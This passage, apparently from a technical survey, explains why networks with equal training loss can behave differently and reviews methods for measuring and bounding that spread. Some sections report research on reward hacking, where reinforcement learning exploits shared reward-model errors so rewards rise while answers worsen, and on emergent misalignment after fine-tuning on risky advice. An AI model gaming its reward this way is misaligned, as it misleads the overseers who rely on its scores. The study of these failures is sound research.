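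Language models did poorly when asked for this probability directly. A better method had one model inspect the dataset and another rate how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined the ratings with how common the misbehaviour was in earlier fine-tuning runs and in the model before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested the method on datasets and stronger models not used to build the formula. Given a random case where misbehaviour increased and another where it did not, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of case, its yes-or-no forecasts were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

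The dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the kind of misbehaviour did. This supports the view that data strongly influence how often a model misbehaves. But the researchers had deliberately put bad behaviour in many of the datasets, which gives the data an unusually large effect. They also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice among four options may not predict what it writes in a conversation. Even a correct forecast of how often a model misbehaves would not identify its worst answer.

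### How reward models learn and where they disagree

Developers often train a language model using a second network, a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a score. They train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same request, with the better answer in each pair marked by a person. The difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, by the same formula that turns the gap between two logits into a classifier's confidence. A difference of 2, for example, gives a probability of 88%.

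The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a training pair. Adding 100 to the scores of all answers to one request changes neither the loss nor the ranking of those answers, so this difference between minimum-loss reward models is harmless for ranking. A more important difference is that they can disagree on how to rank answers unlike those in the training pairs.

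Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models did about equally well on familiar text. At the largest size, they identified the preferred summary in an average of 71.4% of held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the better reply in a dialogue in 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

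The reward models diverged on new answers written by a language model. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The answer that one reward model ranked highest got significantly lower scores from reward models with other pretraining seeds, and this gap persisted at the larger sizes. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more closely, as the models in the refusal study did.

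Newer reward models show the same instability. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one answer to a simple factual question.

### Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

An answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Suppose that a developer generates K answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score. If all the answers were equally good, this would simply be the answer with the largest error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give an upper limit on the effect. If the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

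√(2v·log K).

With v = 1, this is about 3.0 for 100 answers and 5.3 for a million, so the overstatement grows slowly.

The condition on extreme errors excludes networks with a narrow bump like those in the earlier proofs. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 and scores all others correctly. Its errors also have a variance of about 1, and its average error is 0.001. A search through 100 answers would almost never include the overrated one. A search through a million has a 63% chance of including it, and will then choose it unless some other answer is better by more than 1,000.

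Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights step by step so that high-scoring answers become more common, rather than only choosing among answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes the language model produce more of it. The answers also become less like those in the reward model's training data, so its scores become less reliable. Optimising against a reward model therefore amounts to searching for its worst errors, even if nobody intends this.

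In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the reward models agreed less and less about the language model's answers as reinforcement learning went on. In some runs, the training objective kept improving while the answers got worse according to a larger reward model. This happened most when training used a single reward model. A small simulation by Banerjee and colleagues shows that noise alone can do harm. They optimised a choice among three options using noisy scores, and in 39% of 1,000 trials the result was worse than choosing at random. Avoiding options with uncertain scores reduced this to 0.15%.

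All the reward models share some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all overrated these features, so comparing their scores would not have revealed the problem.

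Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing scores alone cannot reveal such shared errors. If the true quality of some answers were 5 points lower and every reward model's error on them 5 points higher, all the scores would stay the same. Finding the error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a check against known correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports such a check in an experiment where four language models judged solutions to mathematics problems and the reward was the average of their judgements. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising.

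### The search for better-behaved models at equal loss

These comparisons show that runs differ, but not whether a developer could find a safer model that fits the training data equally well. Emergent misalignment offers a way to test this. It occurs when a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A model that gave risky financial advice but otherwise behaved as before could fit the examples too.

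Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for better-behaved models by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice. Some schedules repeatedly increased the step size, which might have moved the model to a different low-loss region. The researchers compared every pair of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a higher harmlessness score (from 0 to 100) than the other. The table gives the largest difference in score among these pairs.

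| Number of test questions | General user questions | Questions from a harmfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 (general) or 320 (harmfulness) | 4.1 | 2.1 |

With 24 questions, one run could look much safer than another that fitted the data less well. With more questions, most of the difference disappeared, as expected if the choice of questions had caused it. Training loss predicted behaviour better. On the 320 questions, the correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75, so models that fitted the risky advice more closely tended to be more harmful. Zhang and colleagues found no model with an equal or lower loss that was clearly less misaligned.

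This is evidence against the idea that low-loss models behave in very different ways, but the search was narrow. All the runs used the same model and data and changed only a small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have ended in the same low-loss region. In the refusal study, too, changing only the last stage of training made little difference, while a new pretraining run made a large one. A search that starts from several pretraining runs could therefore have a different outcome.

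They also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model becomes generally misaligned much more easily than it becomes misaligned only on the topic of its training examples. This suggests that narrowly misaligned solutions exist but that ordinary training seldom finds them. If giving bad advice on everything is simpler for a network than giving it on one topic, the finding would fit the argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues.

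Another objection is that emergent misalignment may be too unstable to count as a distinct kind of solution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

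Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but brittle. This brittleness makes it less likely that a few bad examples lock a model into a dangerous solution. It also means that the length of the answers in the data, which has no bearing on safety, can change how the model behaves afterwards. The study tested each model on only eight questions, with 50 responses to each, and the table above shows how misleading a small set of questions can be.

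### Small models and nearly equal loss

Repeating a pretraining run is expensive, so most seed studies use small models. Chang and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours. Their own largest models have one billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models.

It is unclear whether the largest models from separate training runs would differ less than smaller ones. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models became more alike late in training, but only up to 410 million parameters. In the refusal study, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, for the one data recipe tested at all three sizes. Reward models showed no sign of agreeing at 3 billion parameters.

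Like larger language models, the models in these studies probably did not reach the lowest possible training loss in pretraining. The one-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Some of the differences between seeds might shrink with longer training. The studies therefore show that models with nearly equal loss can fail on different requests, but they do not show this for models with exactly the lowest loss. The formula from singular learning theory also describes nearly equal losses, where a simpler solution has a slightly higher loss than the intended one.

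As with classifiers, the differences between runs are only a lower limit on how much such models can differ. If three models are pretrained on the same data recipe with different seeds, the overall failure rate of a fourth would fall outside the range of the first three half the time.

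## Measuring from one trained network how open an output is

Repeated training runs take a lot of compute. A developer can use less by starting from a network they already have. They work out which small parameter changes would leave the training loss unchanged, and how far those changes would move the output at a particular input.

### Curvature of the loss and the gradient of an output

At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction, so the effect of a small parameter change depends on curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A parameter change δ raises the loss by about

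½·δᵀHδ.

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are perpendicular directions ξ_1, ξ_2, ... in parameter space, and each eigenvalue λ_j is the curvature along ξ_j. A step of length 0.1 along ξ_j raises the loss by 0.05 if λ_j is 10, and by 0.0000005 if λ_j is 0.0001.

The gradient of an output, g(x), lists the derivative of the output at x with respect to each parameter. A small change δ in the parameters changes the output by about g(x)·δ. Unlike the gradient used in training, g(x) doesn't require a target, so a developer can calculate it for any new input.

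Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, combine the two. They treat the m directions with the largest curvature as settled by the training data and all the others as flat. Their score is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions,

E_m(x) = √(Σ (ξ_j·g(x))²), summed over j > m.

In the two-weight network, the loss 5·(w1 − 2)² has a curvature of 10 along w1 and 0 along w2. The output w1·x1 + w2·x2 has the gradient (x1, x2) with respect to the weights, so with m = 1 the score is the size of x2. The score is 1 at (1, 1), where the output can be anything, and 0 at (3, 0), where every zero-loss network outputs 6. It is also 0 at the distant input (1000, 0). At (1, 0.001) the score is 0.001, because w2 must move a thousand times as far as at (1, 1) to change the output by the same amount.

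A flat direction doesn't raise the score if moving along it leaves the network's output unchanged at every input. For example, suppose a network with output u·v·x is trained to map 1 to 2. At u = 1 and v = 2, it has a flat direction along (1, −2). The gradient of the output with respect to (u, v) is (2x, x), which is perpendicular to that direction, so the score is 0 at every input. This is the right score because every exact fit has uv = 2 and therefore computes 2x.

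### From the score to a spread and a maximum

Suppose we change the parameters at random in the flat directions only, with an independent change of standard deviation s along each. The output then changes by a sum of independent terms, each with variance s²·(ξ_j·g(x))². The variances add up, so the output has a standard deviation of

s·E_m(x).

This holds to the extent that outputs change linearly with the parameters. For example, if the gradient has components 3 and 4 in two flat directions, the score is 5, and random changes with s = 0.1 spread the output by 0.5.

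The score also gives the most that a step of length r in the flat directions can change the output, which is r·E_m(x). The step that changes it most points along the flat part of the gradient. In the example, a step of length 0.1 in the proportions 3 to 4 changes the output by 0.5.

In a large network, the maximum is much larger than the spread. A random change with standard deviation s in each of k flat directions has a length of about s·√k and typically moves the output by s·E_m(x). The worst step of the same length moves it √k times as much. With a million flat directions, that is about a thousand times the typical effect, and a random sample will practically never include a step that comes close to it.

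We can also limit the rise in the loss instead of the length of the step. If the loss may rise by at most τ, the largest linearised change in the output is

√(2τ·Σ (ξ_j·g(x))²/λ_j),

where the sum now runs over all directions. Take the version of the two-weight network with a third example, in which w2 has a curvature of 0.0002 when w1 stays at 2. A tolerance of 0.01 then lets the output at (1, 1) move by √(0.02/0.0002) = 10 through w2 alone, which agrees with the range of −8 to 12 found earlier.

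The Laplace approximation, an older estimate of uncertainty, uses the same sum. Madras and colleagues point out that the approximation fails when predictions are open, because it divides by curvatures close to zero, so small errors in those curvatures change the estimate enormously. The score avoids this division, but as a result it doesn't measure how far the parameters can move before the loss rises too much.

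### Calculating the score

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to store. Madras and colleagues avoid storing it.

1. Estimate the m directions of largest curvature with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the Hessian with individual vectors. Standard software can calculate these without the full matrix.
2. Calculate the gradient of the output at the new input.
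3. Subtract the parts of the gradient that lie along the m directions. The length of the remainder is the score.

The first step has to be done only once per network. Its main requirement is memory, since each direction contains one number for every parameter. For an image classifier with 1.37 million parameters, Madras and colleagues used 3,000 directions, which is about 4.1 billion numbers.

If m is too small, the score includes directions that the data determine, so it comes out too high. In the two-weight network with m = 0, the score at (3, 0) is 3 instead of 0. If m is too large, the score leaves out flat directions. In the same network with m = 2, it is 0 everywhere. Madras and colleagues have no general rule for choosing m, and they chose it partly based on available memory.

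### Agreement with retrained networks

To test the score, Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four small tabular datasets. They compared the score for each test input with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 for wine quality, 0.76 for both Boston house prices and abalone, and 0.50 for diabetes, where the predictions varied much more. The score accounts for between a quarter and three quarters of the variation in disagreement. But they first averaged the score over all 20 networks. A developer would have only one network, and its score may track disagreement less well.

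In another test, they added features to the tables, each a fixed mixture of two existing features. A network could fit the training data equally well using the mixtures or the original features. For some test inputs, they then drew the added features independently, so that each value was ordinary but the combination was new. The score identified these inputs better than three measures of distance to the nearest training example did.

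The results were much weaker for photographs of faces. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs in which the label always matched a second attribute. For example, all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The classifiers were wrong on 1% to 6% of new photographs that kept the match and on 90% to 98% of those that broke it. The score should be higher for photographs that broke the match. When one photograph from each group was compared, the score was higher for the one that broke the match 36%, 54%, 52% and 58% of the time for four pairs of attributes, where guessing would give 50%. A variant based on the gradient of the loss reached 77% and 68% on two pairs but was below 50% on the other two.

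The score may measure openness well despite these failures. If glasses are easier to recognise than sex, nearly every seed may produce a classifier that relies on glasses, and these classifiers would give the same wrong answers. Retraining would show whether they do, but the comparisons with retrained networks covered only small datasets.

A developer can also use the score to decide which data to collect. Starting from 20 labelled images, Madras and colleagues repeatedly labelled the ten highest-scoring images out of a random 500, using the loss-gradient variant of the score. On both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, this led to fewer errors than labelling random images.

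### Random networks with the same training outputs

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, replace the condition of a flat loss with a more direct one. They allow only parameter changes that leave the outputs on all training examples unchanged, again in the linear approximation. If J is the matrix whose rows are the output gradients at the training examples, these are the changes δ with

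Jδ = 0.

For an exact fit with squared loss, the two conditions are equivalent because the Hessian is 2JᵀJ. In the two-weight network, the rows of J are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which gives the curvatures 10 and 0 as before. Without an exact fit, the Hessian has extra terms that depend on the remaining errors, so a direction can be flat for the loss and still change the training outputs.

Miani and colleagues draw a random parameter change, remove the part that would alter any training output, and add the rest to the trained parameters. Repeating this gives a sample of nearby networks whose outputs, in the linear approximation, are identical on every training example. Miani and colleagues prove that the outputs vary at a new input x if adding g(x) to J as a row increases the rank of J (its number of independent rows). For (1, 1) the rank rises from 1 to 2, so the output varies. The row (3, 0) is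 three times (1, 0), so the rank stays at 1 and the output at (3, 0) doesn't vary. In a large network nearly every new input meets the condition, so it is more useful to know how much the output varies.

Removing the unwanted part exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training output. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, that matrix has 250 billion entries. Miani and colleagues instead use John von Neumann's method of alternating projections, which handles one small batch of examples at a time. It removes the part of the change that would alter the outputs on the first batch, then does the same for each later batch. Each correction can partly undo the earlier ones, so the method goes through all the batches many times.

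Suppose a network has three parameters and two training examples, with output gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Only changes to the third parameter leave both outputs unchanged. Starting from the random change (1, 2, 3), the first correction gives (0, 2, 3) and the second gives (−1, 1, 3). Another pass gives (0, 1, 3) and then (−0.5, 0.5, 3). Each pass after the first halves the unwanted change to the first two parameters, so the result approaches (0, 0, 3). If the second gradient were (10, 1, 0), almost parallel to the first, halving the unwanted change would take about 70 passes.

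A pass takes about as much computation as one round of training on the full dataset. Miani and colleagues used 1,000 passes for small image classifiers but only 15 for a vision transformer with 28 million parameters, trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. For that network they also used a much looser condition, keeping only each image's loss unchanged, to a first approximation, rather than all 1,000 of its outputs. When a network fits the data exactly under squared loss, this condition excludes no change to the weights, because the slope of every example's loss is zero there. On CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions of the sampled networks left test accuracy at 89.4% under the original condition and lowered it to 85.5% under the weaker one.

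Miani and colleagues mostly judge their method by whether outputs vary more on unfamiliar images. In one experiment, they trained a network with 3.9 million parameters on a collection of face photographs that excluded everyone who was bald or had glasses or a moustache. The table shows how often a photograph from an excluded group got a higher score than a familiar one, with 0.5 corresponding to guessing.

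| Score | Bald | Glasses | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence of one network | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement between ten retrained networks | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Flat-direction score of Madras and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Spread with training outputs unchanged | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Both methods that use a single network did about as well as ten retrained networks, or better. The ImageNet transformer barely benefited. Its score for detecting photographs from another dataset rose from 0.751, using confidence alone, to 0.756, while its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%. All these figures measure unfamiliarity, which is only a stand-in for openness.

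### Learning the size of the spread

Keeping all training outputs unchanged makes sense only if the targets contain little noise. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, also allow changes that alter the fit, with a separate spread. They draw a random vector, split it into a part ε₁ that leaves the loss on each training example unchanged and a perpendicular part ε₂ that does not, and form the network

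θ + σ₁·ε₁ + σ₂·ε₂.

Training adjusts the central parameters θ and both spreads together. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.01 in the two-weight network, the output would have a standard deviation of 0.03 at (3, 0) and about 1 at (1, 1).

The training objective combines the average fit of the sampled networks with a penalty for departing from a prior, a normal distribution of parameters with variance 1/α. In a perfectly flat direction the fit does not depend on σ₁, so the penalty alone determines the best value, σ₁² = 1/α. Quadrupling the prior's variance therefore doubles the spread at (1, 1), even though the data are the same. So the spread can rank inputs by how open their outputs are, but its absolute size depends partly on the researchers' choice of prior.

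The flat directions change as the network trains, and running every projection at each step would be too slow. Fadel and colleagues therefore reuse the previous random vector, mix in fresh noise, and correct it only for the current batch. Even so, they say the main limitation is the amount of computation the method needs. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for ordinary training. With a 21.7-million-parameter network on ten ImageNet classes, it reached 88.7%, compared with 85.2%.

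A clothing classifier's score for recognising digits as unfamiliar rose from 0.728 to 0.898. The loss-preserving method of Miani and colleagues reached 0.914 on the same task without special training. VIKING also produces a different network from the one ordinary training would give, so a developer cannot use the full method to examine a network already in service. Fadel and colleagues found that adjusting only the two spreads around a fixed network also works, but with lower accuracy.

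### Parameter directions that training barely touches

These methods look for flat directions at the end of training. Belrose and Scherlis (2024) instead measured how the final parameters depend on the initial ones, in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*. Their training Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each final parameter with respect to each initial parameter. In the two-weight network, w1 always ends at 2, so the derivative of its final value with respect to its initial value is 0. Training never changes w2, so its derivative is 1.

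They calculated this matrix for a network with 4,810 parameters that classifies small images of handwritten digits. Along about 3,000 directions, a change to the initial parameters stayed almost exactly the same size through training. For one of these directions they tried changes of up to 1,000 units, and the size after training still matched the size before. Training magnified changes along roughly 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750.

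Belrose and Scherlis then shifted the parameters along each direction and measured how much the network's predictions changed. Shifts along the 3,000 untouched directions had almost no effect on held-out digits. On images of random noise, they had about as much effect as shifts along the other directions, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was not much smaller.

A real network therefore has thousands of directions that behave like w2. Each seed gives the weights new random values along these directions, training leaves those values in place, and the network's outputs on very unusual inputs depend on them. Testing on ordinary digits would not reveal this. The directions overlapped strongly between seeds and between networks trained on correct and shuffled labels, so they seem to depend mainly on the training images. Networks trained on images of random noise had hardly any such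 directions.

Few users send images of random noise, and the experiment does not establish how much these directions matter for inputs that are only somewhat unusual. The calculation also takes too much compute for large networks. Belrose and Scherlis only partly extended it to a network about ten times the size.

### Straight steps from a single network

The score and both sampling methods approximate a network using its behaviour very close to the trained parameters, but when the minimum-loss set is curved, a straight step leaves it. In the network with output u·v·x, a step of length 0.1 from (1, 2) along the flat direction lowers the output at the training example from 2 to 1.996. A step of length 1 lowers it to 1.6, which is no longer a good fit.

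A more serious problem is that an open output can have a score of 0. Suppose we replace w2 with a product of two weights, so that the network outputs w1·x1 + a·b·x2, and train it on the original two examples. At a = b = 0, the gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for w1 and 0 for a and b, so the score is 0 and the output appears settled. But a = b = 30 also fits the data exactly and gives an output of 902. Training could plausibly lead to a = b = 0, since weight decay pushes both weights towards 0.

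The score also depends on how a network represents its function. With a = b = 1, the score at (1, 1) is about 1.4. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the score is about 10. Scores from different networks are therefore hard to compare, and no fixed threshold separates settled outputs from open ones.

Madras and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't replace retraining, because separate runs can end in different low-loss regions. The 100 copies of BERT fell into two such regions, and the two groups gave very different answers to sentences with swapped words. Measurements around a copy in one region would not show how copies in the other behave. Finding those copies takes a wider search, like those in the next section.

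The linear approximation is exact when only the last layer's weights change. If the flat directions have exactly zero curvature, a score above 0 for these weights therefore means that networks that fit the training data exactly can give any output at that input, as in the earlier proofs. A score of 0 proves only that all networks with the same hidden layers and the same training outputs agree at that input. When there are more training examples than last-layer weights, the score is usually 0 for every input, even if changes to the earlier layers could change the output a lot.

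## Looking for the largest disagreement, and guarantees that cover many networks at once

Networks trained from different seeds often make the same mistakes, so comparing them can miss most of the ways equally good networks differ. Researchers can search for these differences more directly by adding disagreement to the training objective. For the two-weight network, they would train two copies on the original two examples while rewarding any difference between their outputs at (1, 1). Both copies reach w1 = 2, and their values of w2 move apart as long as training continues. This method requires the input (1, 1) but no target for it.

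### Training networks to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) applies this idea to image and text classifiers. Its running example is a set of labelled photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A classifier can fit these photographs by recognising either the animal or the background. The two solutions give different labels to a photograph of a cow in the desert.

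Their network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. In the first stage, "diversify", training minimises

Σ L_fit(f_i) + λ₁·Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂·Σ L_reg(f_i),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. L_fit is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled new data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. L_reg keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, so that a head can't simply call every new photograph a cow.

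Suppose the new photographs contain all four combinations of animal and background equally often. The predictions of an animal head and a background head are then independent, so their mutual information is zero. Mutual information is log 2 ≈ 0.69 both for two identical heads and for two heads that always give opposite answers, since in each case one answer determines the other. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because a head and its exact opposite rely on the same features. The method therefore finds different kinds of solution but not the largest possible disagreement, since the animal and background heads agree on half of the new photographs.

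In the second stage, "disambiguate", the developer labels the few new inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which every labelled waterbird appeared against water and every labelled landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing between them with new labels raised this only to 36.0%. Choosing between two heads trained to differ gave 82.4%. The extra labels helped much only when one of the candidates had learned to recognise the birds.

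This success depended on unlabelled photographs that included the missing combinations. If no photograph shows a waterbird on land, the heads can't learn to disagree about that combination. Rare harmful inputs can be missing from the unlabelled data as easily as from a test set.

### Counting different solutions

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define the degree of underspecification as a ratio of volumes,

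vol(H′)/vol(H).

H is the set of all networks with a given architecture. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every network has a low loss on training and validation data and any two networks almost always disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The definition is for yes-or-no tasks, where at least two of any three networks must give the same answer for a given input. Taken literally, it therefore allows only two different functions in H′.

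Teney and colleagues train several networks together to see how many can fit the data while relying on different features. A network's input gradient lists how fast its output changes with each number in the input. They penalise the squared cosine of the angle between the networks' gradients, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular.

The input gradient of the two-weight network is (w1, w2). Two exact fits have perpendicular gradients, (2, 2) and (2, −2). A third fit with gradient (2, c) would need c = −2 to be perpendicular to the first and c = 2 to be perpendicular to the second, so no third fit can be added. But if x2 is also zero in every input the network receives in use, the two fits always give the same outputs. Teney and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the gradients close to the directions in which realistic inputs vary, which they estimate from unlabelled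 data. With x2 always zero, only the x1 direction remains, and the number of fits with mutually perpendicular gradients falls from two to one.

The experiments used collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. Ordinary training used only the easiest picture, a handwritten 0 or 1. It scored 99.8% when that picture determined the right answer and about 50%, no better than guessing, when any of the others did. Without the penalty for unrealistic directions, even 1,024 networks trained to differ left much of the information unused, because many relied on one or a few pixels. With the penalty, eight networks were enough. After some fine-tuning, the best network for each picture averaged 84.8%, close to the 85.5% from training directly on the test conditions.

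These figures assume that someone can pick the right network for each condition. Teney and colleagues also leave for future work whether the number of networks that fit reliably measures underspecification. A low count may only mean that training failed to find other solutions.

### An error bound from the largest disagreement

The search for disagreement can also give an upper limit on a classifier's average error on new data. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from the difference

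Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

This disagreement discrepancy is the share of new inputs on which classifiers h and h′ disagree, minus the share of familiar inputs on which they disagree. If y* is the function that always gives the right answer, disagreement with y* is simply error, so

error of h on new data = error of h on familiar data + Δ(h, y*).

Nobody knows y* on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train another classifier, the critic, to agree with h on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Their key assumption is that the critic h′ finds at least as large a discrepancy as the right answers would:

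Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new data is at most

ε_S + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T)·log(1/δ)/(2·n_S·n_T)),

where ε_S is the measured error on n_S familiar examples, and n_T is the number of new inputs. The square root allows for sampling error.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of 10,000 familiar images. The critic disagrees with it on 2% of those images and on 22% of 10,000 new ones, so the discrepancy is 20%. For δ = 0.01 the square-root term is 3.4%, so the error on new images is at most 5% + 20% + 3.4% = 28.4%. With only 68 new images, as in the smallest of Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the square-root term would be about 19% and the limit about 44%.

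If the critic could be any function, it could agree with h on every familiar image and contradict it on all others. The discrepancy would be close to 100%, and the bound would be uninformative. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore limit the critic to linear functions of the classifier's last hidden layer or of its logits. They argue that even this limited critic should find a larger discrepancy than the right answers produce, because it is trained to make h fail and the right answers are not chosen to do so. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

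They tested it on 11 image collections. The table compares two kinds of critic with the most cautious of four earlier methods, which estimates the error but is not designed to bound it. A limit holds if the true error does not exceed it. The gap is the average distance between the limit and the true error, in percentage points.

| Method | Limits that held, most training methods | Gap | Limits that held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
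|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on the last hidden layer | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on the logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Earlier estimate | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Domain-adversarial training teaches a network features that do not reveal whether an input is familiar or new. The critic then has little information to use, so it may find no disagreement even when the classifier is often wrong. A developer therefore can't rely on the assumption just because it held for networks trained in other ways.

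The bound limits only the average error, not the error on any particular input or the harm that a mistake can do.

### When the search misses the largest disagreement

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly, and researchers use smooth losses instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that two such losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can miss the largest disagreement when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

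If a classifier has ten classes and one type of image makes up 7% of the familiar data and 10% of the new data, a critic that contradicts the classifier on these images adds 10 points of disagreement on new data and 7 on familiar data. This raises the discrepancy by 3 points. But the critic that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's loss agrees with the classifier on these images. The loss pushes the logit of the classifier's chosen class below the average of all the others, although disagreement requires only one other class to have a higher logit. With ten classes, this problem affects inputs that are 56% to 100% as common in the familiar data as in the new data.

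Missing a disagreement makes the bound look tighter than it is, which could make a model seem safer than it is. Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's chosen class. This loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of dataset and model. But when they set the allowed probability of failure very low, the bounds failed more often than allowed with either loss.

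*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which the critic disagrees more than necessary. This can happen where familiar and new inputs overlap, because the critic is rewarded there both for agreeing and for disagreeing. *ODD* reduces the reward for disagreement on new inputs that look familiar. Its limits are tighter in practice, but they also depend on the assumption that, in the overlap, the classifier does no worse on new data than on familiar data.

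### Refusing to answer where fitting classifiers disagree

A classifier that may refuse to answer can have a stronger guarantee. Suppose the task is to learn which numbers lie in an unknown interval, and the training data show that 3 and 5 are inside and 1 and 8 are outside. Every interval that fits these data contains all numbers from 3 to 5 and none below 1 or above 8. These intervals differ only in which numbers they contain between 1 and 3 and between 5 and 8. A classifier that refuses to answer for numbers in those two ranges, and otherwise gives the answer that all these intervals share, is never wrong as long as the true set is an interval.

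Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron, for any chosen class of yes-or-no functions.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the functions in the class that agree with h on all the training examples, find the one that disagrees with it on the most unlabelled test inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree.
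4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, until no such function disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The proof assumes that the right answers come from a function in the class, so that function also fits the training data. If h still gave wrong answers on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the right function would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

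The algorithm must also avoid refusing too much, since a classifier that always refuses is never wrong. As *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes, a guarantee is worthless unless it limits refusals on inputs like the training data. With n training examples and n test inputs, and with ε set to the value below, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers on the test inputs and the share of refusals on fresh ordinary inputs are each at most

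√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the limit is 2.0%. This limit holds even if an attacker who knows h chooses the test inputs.

The guarantee is usually vacuous for over-parametrised networks. If a class of networks can fit any labels on the n training inputs, its VC dimension is at least n, and the formula gives a value above 1. If the networks can fit any labels on the training and test inputs together, some network contradicts h on every new test input, so Rejectron refuses them all. A better algorithm can't fully solve this, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, errors and refusals together must be at least of order √(d/n).

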